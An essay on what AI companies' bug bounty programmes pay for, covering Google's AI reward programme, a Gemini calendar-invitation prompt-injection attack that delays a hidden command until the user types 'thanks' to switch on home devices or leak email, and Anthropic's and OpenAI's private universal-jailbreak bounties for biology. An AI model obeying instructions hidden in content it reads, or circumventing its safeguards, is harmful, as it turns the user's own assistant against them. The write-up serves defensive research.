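# Which harms AI companies' bug bounty programmes should pay researchers to report

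## How bug bounties work, and what counts as a bug in an AI system

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outside researchers for reports of flaws that meet published rules. The rules set a scope, the list of products and kinds of flaw the programme will pay for. Many programmes also promise safe harbour, meaning the company will not sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and keep to the rules. Software companies have offered bug bounties since the 1990s. AI companies began doing so in the 2020s, and had to decide whether a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent has a bug in the same sense as a browser with a memory error.

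Bug bounties began partly as a joke in 1983, when a startup called Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle (a "bug") to anyone who found a bug in its operating system, according to Communications of the ACM's *Bounties Mount for Bugs*. In 1995 Netscape offered cash and merchandise for security bugs in a test version of its browser. Mozilla offered $500 for critical security bugs in 2004, according to Duo's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, an oral history of the trade. Google was paying $1,337 a bug by 2010, writes Luta Security, whose founder launched Microsoft's first bounties. From 2012 the platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd ran programmes for companies that did not want to run their own, and in 2016 the US Department of Defense hired HackerOne for its Hack the Pentagon programme.

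### One software report, from submission to payment

On 30 September 2023, Jay Satiro reported a flaw in curl, a free program and code library that moves data over the internet. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *How I made a heap overflow in curl* (2023) that it has over twenty billion installed copies. The flaw concerned proxies, servers that pass on traffic for others. One common type of proxy accepts host names of at most 255 bytes. If a name was longer, curl was meant to look up the address itself, and it stored that decision in a variable. But the function containing the variable ran several times while a connection opened, and each run reset it. If the proxy answered slowly, curl lost the decision and copied the long name into a block of memory that could be too small to hold it.

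Satiro's HackerOne report *CVE-2023-38545* (raysatiro, 2023) lists four conditions for the overflow and goes through the code step by step. It also includes a proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw is real and that an attacker can exploit it. In this case, it was a short script that redirects curl to a host name of 65,535 letter As. The program crashed trying to read the memory address 0x41414141. Because 41 is the computer's code for a capital A, the crash showed that Satiro's text had landed where the program expected an address. He also attached a patch.

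The next step is triage, which means sorting the incoming reports, reproducing them and rating how serious they are. GitLab, which makes a platform for software developers, publishes its procedure in *HackerOne Process*. HackerOne's staff first check that they can reproduce the reported flaw. GitLab's engineers then look for an earlier report of the same flaw, calculate a severity score, and open an internal ticket with a due date. They may pay part of the reward at this point. GitLab makes the details public 90 days after the patch ships.

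The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. An engineer answers fixed questions about how an attacker reaches the system, how hard the attack is, and whether the victim has to do anything. Other questions cover the damage to confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can alter it) and availability (whether the system keeps running). In the versions now in use, 7.0 to 8.9 counts as High and anything above that as Critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) cautions in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". A base score describes the flaw itself, not how likely anyone is to exploit it. GitLab also uses the score to set the reward.

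curl rated Satiro's flaw High and released the repair on 11 October, eleven days after his report, according to curl's *CVE-2023-38545* (2023). The new version returns an error when a name is too long, and the developers added a test for that case. Satiro received $4,660, the largest bounty in curl's history at that point, and the curl project received another $1,165.

The duplicate check matters because programmes normally reward only the first person to report a flaw. Pedram Amini, who ran early schemes for buying vulnerabilities, told Duo about three researchers in different parts of the world who had found the same bug in three different ways. With software, an engineer can settle such a case by checking which part of the code each attack exploits. HackerOne's *Report States* also counts reports as duplicates if a single fix resolves them. If a later report of a known flaw demonstrates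 a greater impact, GitLab pays that researcher the difference in bounty.

### Other ways to hear about a flaw

A company can invite reports without paying for them. A vulnerability disclosure policy gives researchers an address for reports, lists the testing they may do and promises not to take them to court. In *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to publish such policies but did not require them to run bounties. CISA noted that paying can attract people who would not otherwise look for bugs, but may also bring in more low-quality reports.

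A company can instead hire testers. Security firms call this penetration testing, and AI companies mostly call it red-teaming. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* classes penetration testing as a private arrangement. The company chooses the testers and pays for their time whether or not they find anything. It can also require secrecy and give them access to systems that the public cannot reach.

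The boundaries between bug bounties, hired testing and open reporting channels are not sharp. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024) offered a bounty only to invited researchers, which makes it somewhat like hired testing. It also gave everyone else an email address for safety reports, without mentioning a reward. So a company that leaves a harm out of its bounty may still want to hear about it. When it chooses which harms to include, it is deciding whether offering cash to strangers is a good way to find out about them.

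### Where a language model differs from curl

By 2023 two companies had given opposite answers on whether to pay researchers for reporting problems with a model's behaviour. The first was Twitter, which accepted entries to its *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* from 30 July to 6 August 2021. The challenge covered the AI model that cropped pictures in users' feeds. Entrants could inspect the code, and the winners shared $7,000, Tech Brew (2021) reported. The winning entry showed that the model favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. Another found that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reported that the hardest part was the marking scheme, which had to be concrete enough to compare entries and broad enough to include harms nobody had thought of.

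OpenAI, by contrast, refused to pay for reports about what its models wrote. It opened a security bounty on 11 April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). The bounty excluded jailbreaks, malicious code that a model writes on request, and invented answers. Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model so that it gives its own user help that its safeguards should block. OpenAI explained in the rules that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Researchers could report them through a feedback form, unpaid but with safe harbour. A finding about model output could earn money only if it also had a security impact on one of OpenAI's services that the company could verify directly.

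That argument combines several differences between a model and a program like curl, and some of them support it more strongly than others.

Chatbot failures can be hard to reproduce because a chatbot normally picks each word partly at random. It may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it fully on the next. Ordinary software can also behave inconsistently. Satiro's crash depended on when the proxy replied, so he told the curl developers to run his command repeatedly until it crashed, but he could also give them a few lines of code that forced the delay. An outsider using a hosted chatbot can't force the failure in this way, and should instead report how many attempts succeeded out of the total. Checking such a report takes longer, and people can disagree about how high the success rate must be to count as a bug, but checking is still possible.

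Flaws in a language model are harder to repair than bugs in ordinary code. Stenberg wrote of his own mistake that, reading the code now, "it is impossible not to see the bug". Nobody can read a language model in that way, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and there may be no single line to patch. The company can retrain the model or add a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Either remedy may miss a rewording of the same attack, and may also start blocking harmless requests. Twitter's researchers traced the biases in their cropping model largely to its training data, which recorded where people had looked. The company responded by cropping far fewer pictures, a change already under way before the contest.

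A problem can qualify for a bounty even if it can't be patched. GitLab rewards researchers who find leaked passwords and access tokens, although its handbook says that in these cases "there is nothing to patch". Its engineers cancel the token and use a separate price list, rather than a CVSS severity score, to set the reward.

Duplicate reports cause more trouble. If one researcher gets forbidden instructions out of a model by asking for a poem, and another by asking it to play a chemistry teacher, the two prompts may exploit one weakness or two, and there is no code to check. HackerOne's rule about single fixes gives a strange result here, because if one new classifier blocks a thousand jailbreaks, 999 of them become duplicates after the fact. Paying for each prompt separately is no better, since it rewards people for rewording. Anthropic's 2024 bounty avoided some of these problems by paying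 for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work across a wide range of forbidden requests, so the wording of any one prompt mattered less. It tested each technique against a set number of harmful questions.

People sometimes disagree about whether anything went wrong. *To Err is AI* (2024), a study of a flaw-reporting contest at the DEF CON hacker convention, points to two incidents in which lawyers filed court briefs citing cases that a language model had made up. The lawyers got into trouble, but the model had produced plausible text, as it was designed to do. The study concludes that "vulnerability" is not always a useful concept for systems that work by probability. Companies use the same argument to reject reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a survey of AI vendors' reporting policies, found that seven vendors excluded some AI flaws because they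 considered the supposed attack to be expected behaviour from the model.

### Five harms of different kinds

Five harms come up repeatedly in arguments over what AI bounties should cover: help with weapons, help with cyberattacks, prompt injection, data leakage, and harmful actions by AI agents. The list is not complete, and *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that many programmes also leave out bias and misinformation. The five are different kinds of thing, so listing them side by side, as people often do, is misleading.

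Help with weapons or cyberattacks is a form of misuse, in which the user wants to do harm, the model assists, and the victims are other people. The relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much more the system helps a person cause harm than the other tools and information available to them. A model that repeats a page from a school chemistry book gives no uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming.

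Prompt injection is a method of attack with a direct and an indirect form. In the direct form, a user types instructions that override the developer's, for instance to make a shop's chatbot reveal its confidential set-up. This overlaps with jailbreaking, since a user may override the developer to get forbidden help. In the indirect form, which OpenAI calls third-party prompt injection, the user is the victim. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and these hijack the user's AI system when it reads them.

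Data leakage and harmful actions are outcomes, and each can have several causes. Harmful actions mostly involve agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things such as browse the web, send email or run code. An agent can also do damage without an attacker.

Suppose a man lets an agent sort his email. A stranger sends him a message with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The agent processes the hidden text and forwards everything. A report of this attack fits three categories, because the method was indirect prompt injection, the result was a leak of private data, and the forwarding was itself a harmful action. OpenAI (2026) puts all three into a single clause of its newer Safety Bug Bounty. The clause covers text from attackers that hijacks a victim's agent into taking a harmful action or leaking sensitive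 information.

If a programme instead set a different price for each category, the researcher would file under whichever paid best. It makes more sense to treat the method and the outcome separately. The severity of the flaw depends on the outcome, since the same hidden text could have made the agent answer in rhyme, which would have harmed nobody. Engineers can use the method to decide where to make a fix, and they may not need to change the model. Requiring the owner's approval before the agent forwards mail in bulk would have stopped this attack.

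CVSS can score the forwarded inbox, which is a loss of confidentiality, but it is poorly suited to misuse, the harm that could kill the most people. Under the definition NVD applies, a vulnerability must affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a model that gives its user a recipe for a pathogen leaves the company's data private, unaltered and online. One could call the failed safeguard a loss of integrity, but the score would still measure damage to a computer system.

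### Five tests for deciding what to pay for

A company that is choosing its scope therefore needs questions that apply to all five harms, whatever kind each one is.

1. How severe is the harm? This takes in the number of people it could reach and whether anyone could undo it. For misuse it also takes in uplift.

2. What do outsiders add? curl's developers had run automated checks on their code repeatedly, and the flaw still sat there for 1,315 days. Outsiders also find things that they then keep to themselves. Charlie Miller, a security researcher, told Duo that he once held back a working attack on Apple's Safari browser because he saw little to gain from reporting it, and won a contest with it a year later. A bounty is worth less where the company's own staff could find the same flaws with a script.

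3. Can the company verify the report? Satiro's crash was plain to anyone who ran his script. Whether a page of laboratory instructions would really work is a question for a specialist, and trying them out is not an option.

4. Can the company fix the flaw? A fix may be a patch, a cancelled token, a new classifier or a permission taken away from an agent. If nothing will change as a result of the report, the money has bought only information, which may still be worth having but is worth less.

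5. Does the search itself create danger? The curl script could crash a program on the tester's own machine. A researcher who proves that a model will give out weapons instructions now possesses them, and so does everyone who handles the report. Leaks raise a milder version of the problem: OpenAI tells researchers who come upon other people's data to stop testing, report at once and delete every copy.

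## Google's programme: jailbreaks excluded, hijacked products paid for

Google pays researchers who show that an attacker can turn one of its AI products against the person using it. It does not pay researchers who get the product to break its own rules for them. Both halves of that policy go back to October 2023, when Google first offered rewards for flaws in generative AI, and both survived in October 2025, when it opened a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. ("Vulnerability reward program", or VRP, is Google's term for a bug bounty.)

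Between those dates, reports about AI abuse went to Google's Abuse VRP. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can do unexpected damage when somebody uses it in an unexpected way, for example by flooding Google Maps with fake reviews. Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, the Google managers who announced the new programme, admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

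### What Google pays for

The earlier rules sorted AI flaws largely by method. Google (2023) had a category for prompt attacks, and paid for a prompt injection if the victim could not see it and it changed the victim's account or assets. It also paid researchers who extracted a product's hidden setup text, but only if the text contained sensitive information. Other categories covered private training data that a model could repeat word for word, hidden triggers planted in a model, and model theft.

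The 2025 programme has eight categories, labelled S1, S2 and A1 to A6, based mostly on the outcome of an attack. S1, the most serious, covers what Google calls rogue actions, which are attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". Leaks of sensitive data come next. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that Google also pays for theft of a model's parameters, lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, unauthorised use of features on its servers, and attacks that persistently stop a product working. Phishing qualifies if an attacker can put a convincing fake on a Google-branded page that other users will see, without a warning that a user wrote it.

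The reward also depends on the product. Google's flagship tier takes in the AI features of Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. The standard tier includes the lesser Workspace applications, AI Studio (a tool for developers) and Jules (a coding agent). Most other products with AI built in fall into a tier called "other". SecurityWeek and Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* give these ceilings:

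| Attack | Product tier | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue action | Flagship | $20,000 |
| Rogue action | Standard | $15,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Flagship or standard | $15,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Other | $10,000 |
| Phishing enablement or model theft | Best case | $5,000 |

Google multiplies the base reward for a well-written or novel report, which can raise a $20,000 reward to $30,000. A single panel checks each report against both the abuse and security tables and pays the higher amount, so researchers have no reason to pick a label for its reward. Researchers must verify the flaw before reporting it and explain in plain language what in-scope threat it creates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

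Google treats direct and indirect prompt injection differently, which explains most of the disagreement among news outlets about whether its programme covers prompt injection. When a user types instructions to override Gemini's own, Google considers it a content problem and pays nothing. An indirect injection, such as a stranger's hidden instruction that makes Gemini unlock someone's front door, counts as a rogue action and could earn the researcher who reports it the top reward. SecurityWeek listed prompt injection among the exclusions, while TechRadar listed it among the things Google would pay for. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* wrongly said that Google would also pay for jailbreaks and alignment issues (a loose term for a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend).

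### How much it has paid, and to whom

Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, put the total that Google had paid for AI-related reports before the launch at over $430,000. The standing offer to strangers probably accounts for a small part of that. In its first year it drew over 140 reports and paid out just over $50,000, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. Then in April 2025 Google invited selected researchers to a live hacking event in Tokyo. They filed over 70 reports and earned over $400,000, as Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* records. (Those two sums already overshoot $430,000, so Google may not be counting the same things each time.)

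That is about $360 for each report received in the first year and about $5,700 for each one in Tokyo. Perhaps the invited researchers found worse flaws, or the open offer attracted more reports that did not merit a reward. But about one in six of the first year's reports led a product team to change something, which Google says is close to the rate across all its bounties. So AI reports were not unusually poor, at least with jailbreaks out of scope.

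Reports of the new programme's payouts for the whole of 2025 also disagree. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* attributes $350,000 of Google's $890,000 in AI rewards to the programme, while SecurityWeek attributes the full $890,000 to it. By either account, AI is a minor part of Google's spending on bugs.

Google has since announced in *Expanding Transparency* that it will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. The announcement covers the general Google and Alphabet programme and does not mention the AI one. If Google extended this policy to its AI programme, outsiders could read real examples of what its panel accepts as a clear security impact. They would see only hijackings and leaks, because reports of phishing and model theft earn less than $10,000.

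### A calendar invitation that turned on the boiler

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated rogue actions by attacking Google's Gemini-based assistants. These assistants can read a user's calendar and email and control lights, heating and windows in the home.

In these assistants, a central model plans each task and calls on specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and another for home devices. As a precaution, the calendar agent can't start the home agent. It only passes its results back to the central model.

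The attacker first sends the victim a meeting invitation. This requires the victim's email address and a calendar that accepts the invitation, as many do automatically. The meeting's title contains text that imitates the end of a list of events, followed by what look like new instructions for Gemini to do nothing for now, and to turn on the boiler when the victim next types "thanks" or "great".

Later, the victim asks Gemini what is on their calendar this week. The calendar agent reads out the events, and the poisoned title reaches the central model along with them. Nothing visible happens until the victim types "thanks". The central model then calls the home agent, which turns on the boiler. The delay gets the attack past Google's precaution because the central model, rather than the calendar agent, starts the home agent, apparently in response to something the user said.

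The researchers also opened windows and switched on lights by changing the title. Other attacks deleted calendar entries, exfiltrated emails, or started a Zoom call that streamed video of the victim. The researchers demonstrated and filmed 14 scenarios in all, using their own accounts.

Nassi and colleagues then scored each attack by likelihood and by the worst damage it could do to the victim's money, daily life, safety or privacy. They rated nearly all the attacks very likely, because a science graduate with a laptop could prepare one in under a day. They rated the boiler attack a high risk and the window attack critical, since a burglar could climb in or a stranger could take photographs. These ratings are debatable, because "very likely" here means easy to carry out, and the scale does not measure how many people are trying.

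The researchers reported the attacks through Google's bounty on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare a response. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although it had received videos of the attacks, but it also described the work on them as high priority. It made Gemini ask the user to confirm sensitive actions, tightened the handling of links, and added classifiers to detect injected instructions. When the researchers rescored the risks with such defences in place, the scores ranged from very low to medium.

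The 2025 programme lists this kind of attack at the top of its reward table. OODA Loop cites the poisoned calendar event that opened smart shutters as an example of a rogue action. The Gemini apps are flagship products, so a report of such an attack could earn up to $20,000 before any bonus.

Checking such a report takes little expertise. A Google engineer can set up two test accounts and a smart plug, send the invitation from one account to the other, ask Gemini about the week's events, type "thanks" and see whether the plug switches on. The conversation shows that the user never asked for that, so nobody has to judge whether text is accurate or dangerous. The only hazardous thing the test leaves behind is the invitation's title, which the engineer can delete.

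The model's randomness still makes reports hard to verify. In their account of the first year, Google's reviewers complained that they sometimes couldn't reproduce a flaw even from a careful report with a clear video. Related models respond differently, tuning changes over time, and a reviewer who sees nothing can't tell whether the report is wrong or whether "it just happens about once every hundred times". But if the plug switches on once, the reviewer knows that a stranger's words can reach the home agent, and further attempts only establish how often this happens.

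One of the 14 scenarios is harder to place in Google's table. The researchers used an invitation title to make the assistant announce a false medical result to the victim and then viciously abuse them. The attack hijacks the assistant of someone who only asked about meetings, but all it produces is words. It changes no account and leaks nothing, and if it ends with the conversation, it is not lasting manipulation either. It seems to fit none of the categories that SecurityWeek lists, although many people would find it worse than having an attacker turn on their boiler.

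### Google's reasons for leaving jailbreaks out

Google explained the exclusion in its 2024 account of the first year, and again when it opened the new programme. Its 2024 reasons concerned sorting and pricing. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who typed it, so the harm to users is hard to assess. Google also could not find clear rules for deciding when two jailbreaks are duplicates. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, in which case Google might never be able to fix them all.

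In 2025 Google shifted its emphasis to repair, telling researchers that a bounty is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that Google's safety teams deal with such problems through long-term training of the whole model. They want people to use the feedback button inside each product because it records the user's context and the model version. If repair works this way, a single report is of little use by itself, because the team needs to see which kinds of request go wrong across many requests. The team also can't promise any one reporter a fix by a given date.

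The point about sessions holds for a chatbot that swears at someone who asked it to, but not for misuse. A person who gets Gemini to explain how to make a bomb also does so in their own session, but the people at risk are elsewhere. Google's test counts harm to the users of its products, so the most serious jailbreaks rate much the same as trivial ones.

Under its older abuse rules, Google also refused to pay for using an AI product to do something harmful that other tools already made possible, such as answering a harmful question when the answer was already online. This exclusion comes closer to the right question because it roughly tests for uplift, meaning whether the product makes new harm possible. On its own, it would have allowed Google to pay for a jailbreak that produced dangerous instructions nobody could find elsewhere. But the same rules excluded all jailbreaks in a user's own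 session, whatever they produced, so the uplift test had no effect in the most important cases.

The endless supply of jailbreaks is a better argument for excluding them, but it needs some care because the calendar attack also has endless versions. Nassi and colleagues call the attack polymorphic, meaning that the attacker can word the invitation in any number of ways. Google can still accept reports of it because every version enters through the calendar and ends in a command to a device. Requiring Gemini to ask the user before it opens a window would block them all. Google can also treat reports from two researchers as one flaw when only the wording differs.

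Google has no single point at which to block a jailbreak that only produces text. The forbidden answer reaches the user the same way harmless answers do, and asking for confirmation wouldn't help because the user wants the answer. Google can use classifiers and retraining, but a new wording may get past them. It could therefore pay for a thousand jailbreaks, patch each one, and still have a model about as easy to jailbreak as before. A fixed price per prompt would also attract low-effort submissions. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that invalid AI-generated reports have already overwhelmed that programme's reviewers.

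This is a strong argument against paying a fixed price for each jailbreak, but a weaker one against paying only for universal jailbreaks, as Anthropic did in 2024.

The metadata argument is irrelevant to whether Google should pay for reports. Google needs to know which model gave the answer and what came before it. A feedback button collects this information automatically, but a bounty form could collect it too. Google said in 2024 that it would look for ways to gather it for bounty reports while protecting users' privacy, because its reviewers were struggling without it.

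In the same 2024 post, Google said it planned to give grants to chosen researchers to study flaws outside the programme's scope, including jailbreaks, partly to learn how to rate these flaws and spot duplicates. A grant pays for a researcher's time at a cost fixed in advance, however many jailbreaks exist, but Google loses the chance to hear from researchers it hadn't thought to ask.

### The researchers' side

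Google offers everyone else the feedback button next to the chat window. Kotsovinos and Flynn promise no payment, reply or public credit for using it. Under Google's older abuse rules, even a report of a low-probability, low-impact issue earned its author credit in the company's hall of fame. A researcher who spends a month on a jailbreak may reasonably feel that the feedback button is the wrong place to report it.

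Researchers could lose their accounts for testing, which was a more basic complaint than lack of pay. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that most leading AI companies' terms of service forbade the things a safety researcher needs to try. They knew of researchers who had lost access to services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was testing whether its model copied other people's pictures, and gave no warning or justification. Such suspensions, without refunds, soon cost hundreds of dollars.

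At the time, safe harbour mostly covered conventional security work, such as finding a way into someone else's account. It did not cover jailbreaks or getting a model to produce hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes the promise hard to rely on.

Longpre and colleagues therefore asked companies for two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour for research into any flaw in a model's behaviour. In the United States, companies would give up claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and under the part of copyright law that forbids breaking technical locks. The safe harbour would not protect researchers from criminal charges. The second commitment is technical: companies would not suspend researchers' accounts for such testing. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in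 advance and take responsibility if those researchers misused their access. Alternatively, companies could run an open appeals process and restore accounts they had suspended by mistake.

One objection is that anyone who wants a recipe for a nerve agent will claim to be a researcher. The paper has a good answer for lawsuits, since a court looks at what the person did. A genuine researcher can show that they tested only permitted systems, reported the flaw promptly and kept the details private for the agreed period, usually 90 days, while someone who took the recipe and told nobody can't. Account suspensions are harder, because a company watching a stranger extract dangerous material has to act before it knows what they will do with it. The paper concedes that telling researchers from malicious users is the main difficulty. Advance approval looks like the more workable of its remedies for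 the worst material.

The paper has little evidence of how much research the fear of suspension has prevented. It relies on informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, who acknowledge that this leaves out people already put off by the risks. They did hear that some researchers may choose milder attacks over more dangerous ones because they don't know how a company will react. If so, a company that says nothing about jailbreak research may receive many reports of minor problems, such as rude poems, but few about weapons.

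In response to an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought it still unclear which activities this covered. Google instead relies on its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, which makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. Google says these exceptions allow academics and security researchers to report flaws through the feedback buttons. This gives researchers some permission, but it doesn't guarantee that Google will leave their accounts open.

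Longpre and colleagues argue for access and protection, and a company could make both of the commitments they propose without paying researchers. OpenAI's unpaid reporting form went some way towards this in 2023. Google could offer the same protection, reply to researchers and credit them publicly, at little cost beyond staff time.

How much paying for jailbreaks would add depends on what researchers would do without the money. By Google's account, a great many were already studying jailbreaks when it paid nothing for them. Academics earn credit by publishing, and a bounty can interfere with that. Google says "we buy bugs, not silence", but it pays only researchers who give it time to fix a flaw before they go public. That wait is a few months for a calendar attack, but it has no clear end for a jailbreak that Google believes it may never fully fix, unless the company sets a date in advance.

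A researcher who learns how to get instructions for a pathogen out of a model should not publish the method, because others could use it to cause harm. The researcher therefore loses the public credit that usually rewards such work, even though it requires rare skills and may take weeks. A cash payment can provide a reward instead, and Anthropic set up a private bounty for findings of this kind.

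## Biological weapons: private bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay outside researchers who get past the safeguards that stop their models from helping people make biological weapons. Both run these bounties privately, on similar terms. The company vets applicants, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. They then receive a short list of questions that the model should refuse to answer, and must keep the list secret. The full reward goes to a researcher who finds a single technique that gets the model to answer every question.

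Far fewer jailbreaks work on a whole list of questions than on a single one, which eases the concern about endless jailbreaks that deterred Google. The company running the bounty also knows in advance what a successful answer should cover, so it can prepare a marking scheme.

The companies require a single technique that works on every question because of how they expect an amateur to use a chatbot. Sharma, Tong and colleagues argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that an amateur would need help with most of the steps in making a weapon, and that this help would have to be detailed and reliable because an amateur can't tell a good answer from a bad one. If a process has ten independent steps and a jailbreak has a 60% chance of producing a full answer at each, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues, who mostly work at Anthropic,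 used a version of this calculation in which partial answers also help. They still found that safeguards of this strength could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude for a process with many steps.

They call their model illustrative, and its weak point is that it assumes every step is equally hard. A trained biologist might need help with only one or two steps, so a jailbreak that worked on those would be enough. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a post on his programming blog, Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Both companies have paid or offered smaller sums for partial success.

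### Rising rewards and fewer subjects

Anthropic's first offer, in August 2024, was up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It raised the maximum to $25,000 for a round that closed on 18 May 2025 and covered CBRN weapons but not cyberattacks (Anthropic, 2025). Four days later it moved the participants on to its new model, Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had posted on social media or forums, provided they concerned biological threats.

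Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, gives the current terms. The programme now pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. It has no closing date, and all the questions are about biology. Participants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with the same classifiers that protect the public version.

OpenAI started later and has taken a similar approach. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), announced that July, set ten questions on biology and chemistry for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can act through tools. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions on the same subjects that September. The first person to get all ten answered with one prompt would win $25,000, and the first team to do it with several prompts would win $10,000. The winning prompt had to work in a new chat without triggering OpenAI's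 moderation.

In April 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions, all on biology, and dropped the $10,000 prize. It covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the scheme into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

Both companies have therefore dropped chemical weapons from their standing biological bounties. Anthropic has also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI's biological bounties never mentioned. Neither company gives a reason in its bounty rules. The reason probably isn't that the models know less chemistry. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that every leading model it tested could beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work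 in both biology and chemistry.

A better reason to focus on biology is that an infection can spread from its first victims to people anywhere, while a chemical weapon mostly harms those near it. Building a nuclear weapon requires material that no chatbot can supply. If a company has time to review only one kind of report, biology is a sensible choice. But a nerve agent could kill a great many people, and a researcher who gets Claude to explain how to make one can't claim the $35,000.

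### Two attempts to break Claude's safeguards

Anthropic used its first bounty to test Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of safety classifiers. The company wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects (it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas), used Claude to generate many example questions and answers from it, and trained the classifiers on these examples. One classifier checks what the user types, while the other checks the model's answer as it is written and can cut it off partway through.

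Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people from 800 applications, choosing them for their experience, availability and "demonstrated ethical judgment". They counted 183 as active, meaning each had sent at least 15 queries, of which the classifiers had blocked at least three. Participants had two months to get answers to ten CBRN questions out of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic usually gives their total effort as over 3,000 hours, the low end of an estimate based on usage logs. The central estimate was 4,720 hours.

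The participants sent in 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions, even by a lenient standard that required half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained more than five answers. Anthropic still paid $95,000, because the rewards rose with the number of questions answered. That is about $20 per estimated hour of work, which is cheap for skilled testing.

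One report at first seemed to have beaten the whole list. Anthropic investigated and found that a bug in the software around the classifiers let up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer. Bounties have always paid for ordinary programming bugs like this one, and the company learned of it only because it let outsiders attack the complete system.

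The prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. This gave it a large advantage over any real product, because no company could sell a chatbot that refused so many requests.

Anthropic opened its second test to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an announcement that the company later updated with the results, describes eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels in a game. On the third day Anthropic added prizes: $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels, and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. It counted 339 participants, who held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. (Its chart shows the same number passing the first level, so people who failed at once may be missing from the total.)

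Nobody finished in the first five days, but four entrants passed all eight levels in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the jailbreaks to be universal. It considered another borderline because the entrant had to supply parts of the last answer and rework the attack for some other questions. The remaining two did not meet its definition. Anthropic paid the two prizes it had promised and added $25,000 for the other two entrants, bringing the total to $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* also reports four winning teams.

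A week of public attacks achieved what two months of invited ones had not, and probably in fewer hours. This does not show that open contests work better, because the two tests differed in other ways. The second list was shorter and covered a single subject. Participants could also check their answers with an automated grader, whereas people in the first test mostly had one retry after feedback. Anthropic thinks the quick feedback made its system easier to break than it would be for a real attacker, who would have to test the instructions in a laboratory.

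### Whether the reports led to better safeguards

Google had doubted that it could ever fix all its jailbreaks. Anthropic's later rounds are the best available evidence on what fixing them can achieve. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe further testing of the original design, which turned up attacks that worked partly because its classifiers examined questions and answers separately. They replaced it with a classifier that examines the two together, and then looked for cheaper ways to run it. Participants attacked each version with a list of eight CBRN questions:

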